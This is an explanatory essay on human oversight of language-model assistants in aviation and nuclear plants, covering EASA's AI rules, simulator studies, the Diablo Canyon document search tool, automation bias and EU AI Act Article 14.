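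An assistant at a low level can still pose a high risk. One that only recommends which engine to shut down is at Level 1B, but a wrong recommendation could bring down the aircraft. The levels depend on who formally acts, so they do not show how much influence the advice has. EASA seems aware of this problem. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, it warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested asking whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations (EASA, 2026).

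The rules are unfinished. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers Levels 1 and 2 and that a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September.

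In June 2026, EASA also released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which adds Level 3 and more AI techniques. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary by the blogger mefby, says the draft covers large language models and could permit off-the-shelf ones, with strict limits on how critical their function can be. It also says that AI shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. The lower level would be reasonable for a warning system that prevents more accidents than it causes, but the manufacturer would have to measure the benefit with real crews.

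In 2024, EASA was aiming to introduce Level 2 around 2035 and did not expect autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050.

### Few measurements with licensed operators

Few simulator studies have tested language models with licensed pilots, controllers or reactor operators. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It tested a guidance system with novice and expert pilots who worked through preflight checklists in virtual reality. Optical sensors on the head measured brain activity, and software used this to estimate the pilot's workload. A language model combined the estimate with the pilot's behaviour and a set of prepared rules, then adjusted the amount and form of guidance.

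The system is designed to keep a pilot's workload at a good level, not to help the pilot notice wrong guidance. A preflight checklist is also an easy test, because the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot can stop to think. In an emergency, reducing the information shown to a busy pilot might remove something the pilot needs.

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models in the controller's place, in realistic exchanges with pilots and under five styles of instruction. The paper compared their transmissions with a human controller's using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words two texts share in the same order. The best set-up scored 0.31. Because the models replaced the controller, the study offers little evidence about how a controller would work with one.

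That score measures how closely a model's words match the controller's, not how often the model is right. If the controller says "Speedbird one two climb flight level one eight zero" and a model outputs the same order with "descend" instead of "climb", eight of the nine words match and the score is 0.89, although the order could cause a collision. A correct order worded differently would score lower. When the models received a sample transcript, eight of the nine models sounded more like the human controller, but a separate automated judge did not rate their transmissions any better. The paper concludes that models often sound like controllers without making correct decisions. It still recommends ROUGE-L for choosing between models, which seems unwise given that finding.

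The paper recommends keeping current models out of the control loop, but suggests that they could screen recordings, draft routine transmissions or support training simulators. Drafting is the riskiest of these uses, because a controller handling many aircraft may read a fluent draft aloud before noticing that its altitude is wrong.

Two nuclear papers each cover part of the needed study. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) had real operators respond to simulated events in a control room where one operator may run two or more reactors. The crew had three reactor operators, one operator for the steam and turbine side, and a supervisor. After each simulation, they completed the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire and rated their own situation awareness. The study collected these data to generate synthetic data and did not test an assistant.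 Self-ratings of awareness can also mislead, because an operator who has missed a problem may still feel fully aware.

*NuHF Claw* (2026) does describe an assistant, a language-model agent that supports operators as they follow procedures. Its workload figures, however, are software predictions for three reactor operators during an emergency:

| Scale (0–100) | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Operator 3 |
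|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 100 | 70 | 80 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Temporal demand | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Performance (high is good) | 95 | 80 | 80 |
| Effort | 100 | 70 | 80 |
| Frustration | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Overall | 55.8 | 33.3 | 36.7 |

The overall score is the average of the six scales, with performance reversed. The first operator is at the maximum on three scales but scores only a little above the midpoint overall, because the work is hardly physical and the predicted performance is good. A control room that assigned tasks by overall score could therefore miss that an operator had no capacity left. The predictions also don't show whether the assistant reduces workload, or whether operators would notice if it chose the wrong procedure.

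### Document search at Diablo Canyon

The best-known use of a language model at a nuclear plant is searching documents, not controlling the reactor. In November 2024, the utility PG&E announced that Diablo Canyon, California's last operating nuclear plant, would use Neutron Enterprise, a search tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon. The companies called it the first on-site use of generative AI at an American nuclear plant. According to The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used at a nuclear power plant* (2025), the tool helps workers navigate millions of pages of technical reports and regulations, and PG&E is introducing it in stages.

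The search matches text by meaning, using a model that Atomic Canyon and Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed to convert sentences into lists of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, so a search for "pump vibration" can find a report about a "shaking impeller". Latitude Media's *PG&E deploys nation's first generative AI model for nuclear at Diablo Canyon* reports that the model was trained on 53 million pages of public documents from the American nuclear regulator.

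Neutron is meant to find documents, while people operate the plant, but what workers read affects what they do. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that the vendor now describes Neutron as connected to a station's own procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. If a technician asks how to isolate a pump and gets an old version of the procedure, they might close the wrong valve, even though the software has no connection to any valve. Checking the version number against the plant's list of current procedures would catch this error, but it would not reveal a relevant warning that the search had missed.

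EASA's 2026 paper has no authority over an American power station, but it offers a useful principle for such tools. A tool needs formal approval, known as qualification, if people rely on its output in safety-related work without fully and independently verifying it; if they do verify it that way, it may not. The same search tool might or might not need qualification, depending on whether workers open the original document and look for others. A tool accepted on the assumption that everyone checks its output may need to be reassessed after a year of good results, when fewer people do.

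Executives at Diablo Canyon and Atomic Canyon told Utility Dive that the software could eventually have a more direct role in plant construction and operations, and The Markup reports that some lawmakers and AI experts want more safeguards. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a laboratory version of that role. Conventional software calculates values such as total power and average heater temperature, then passes them to a language model with the operator's question. In one sample question, the operator asks the model to "advise if it is safe to increase reactor power". Leaving the arithmetic to conventional software is sensible, but the model still has to judge whether the increase is safe, and an average temperature can look normal while one heater is too hot.

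Aviation is running similar experiments outside the cockpit. At an EASA (2025) conference, Lufthansa Group described how it is investigating a language-model assistant for troubleshooting. EASA also released a survey in which aviation professionals rated their acceptance of eight hypothetical uses of AI at 4.4 out of 7 on average. They worried that people would lose knowledge and skills if AI took over their tasks, as Bainbridge had warned in 1983.

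### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI across many industries, and its Article 14 deals with human oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. Its provider must supply it in a way that enables them, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

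- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that they may tend to rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene or stop it safely

These duties were to start in August 2026 for many systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) explains that the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

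Aviation keeps its own system of approval, so neither date determines when an airline's assistant for pilots must comply. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that when the Commission writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. Article 14 will therefore affect cockpits through EASA's rules, which are unfinished.

A document search tool in a European nuclear plant may not count as high-risk. Cooley reports that the Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component", so an AI function that only assists users will not automatically count as one if its failure poses no risk to health or safety. Automation bias makes workers less likely to notice a bad search result, which weakens any argument by a vendor that the error is harmless because a trained worker reads the result before acting.

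### Is awareness enough?

The AI-trained physicians in Lahore and the pilots who shut down an engine after a false alert showed that awareness does not reliably prevent automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, by focusing on providers, the Act neglects how design and context cause the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the airline or power company decides how many tasks an operator has and how long the shift lasts. Awareness is also hard to verify. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues more generally that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address human oversight. Anyone who had read the warning would pass a questionnaire about it, even if they ignored it at work.

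Awareness is only one item in Article 14 of the Act. The article also requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", which is a stronger requirement, and the unfinished standards could define it as catching a minimum share of errors. For systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, the article already requires, with some exceptions, that two competent people separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

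Aviation and nuclear power are well placed to measure how many of an assistant's errors people catch, because their operators already train in simulators. This catch rate strongly affects safety. If an assistant gives bad advice once in 200 suggestions and crews catch nine in ten of these errors, one suggestion in 2,000 leads to a wrong action. If they catch only half, one in 400 does.

A manufacturer could show with 95% confidence that crews catch at least nine in ten errors by planting one error in a normal simulator session for each of 29 crews. All 29 would have to catch it (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). With 46 crews, one could miss it. A single error in a long session would also test vigilance more realistically than errors in half the cases, which the Lahore physicians faced. But crews expect something to go wrong in a simulator, so they would probably catch fewer errors on an ordinary flight.
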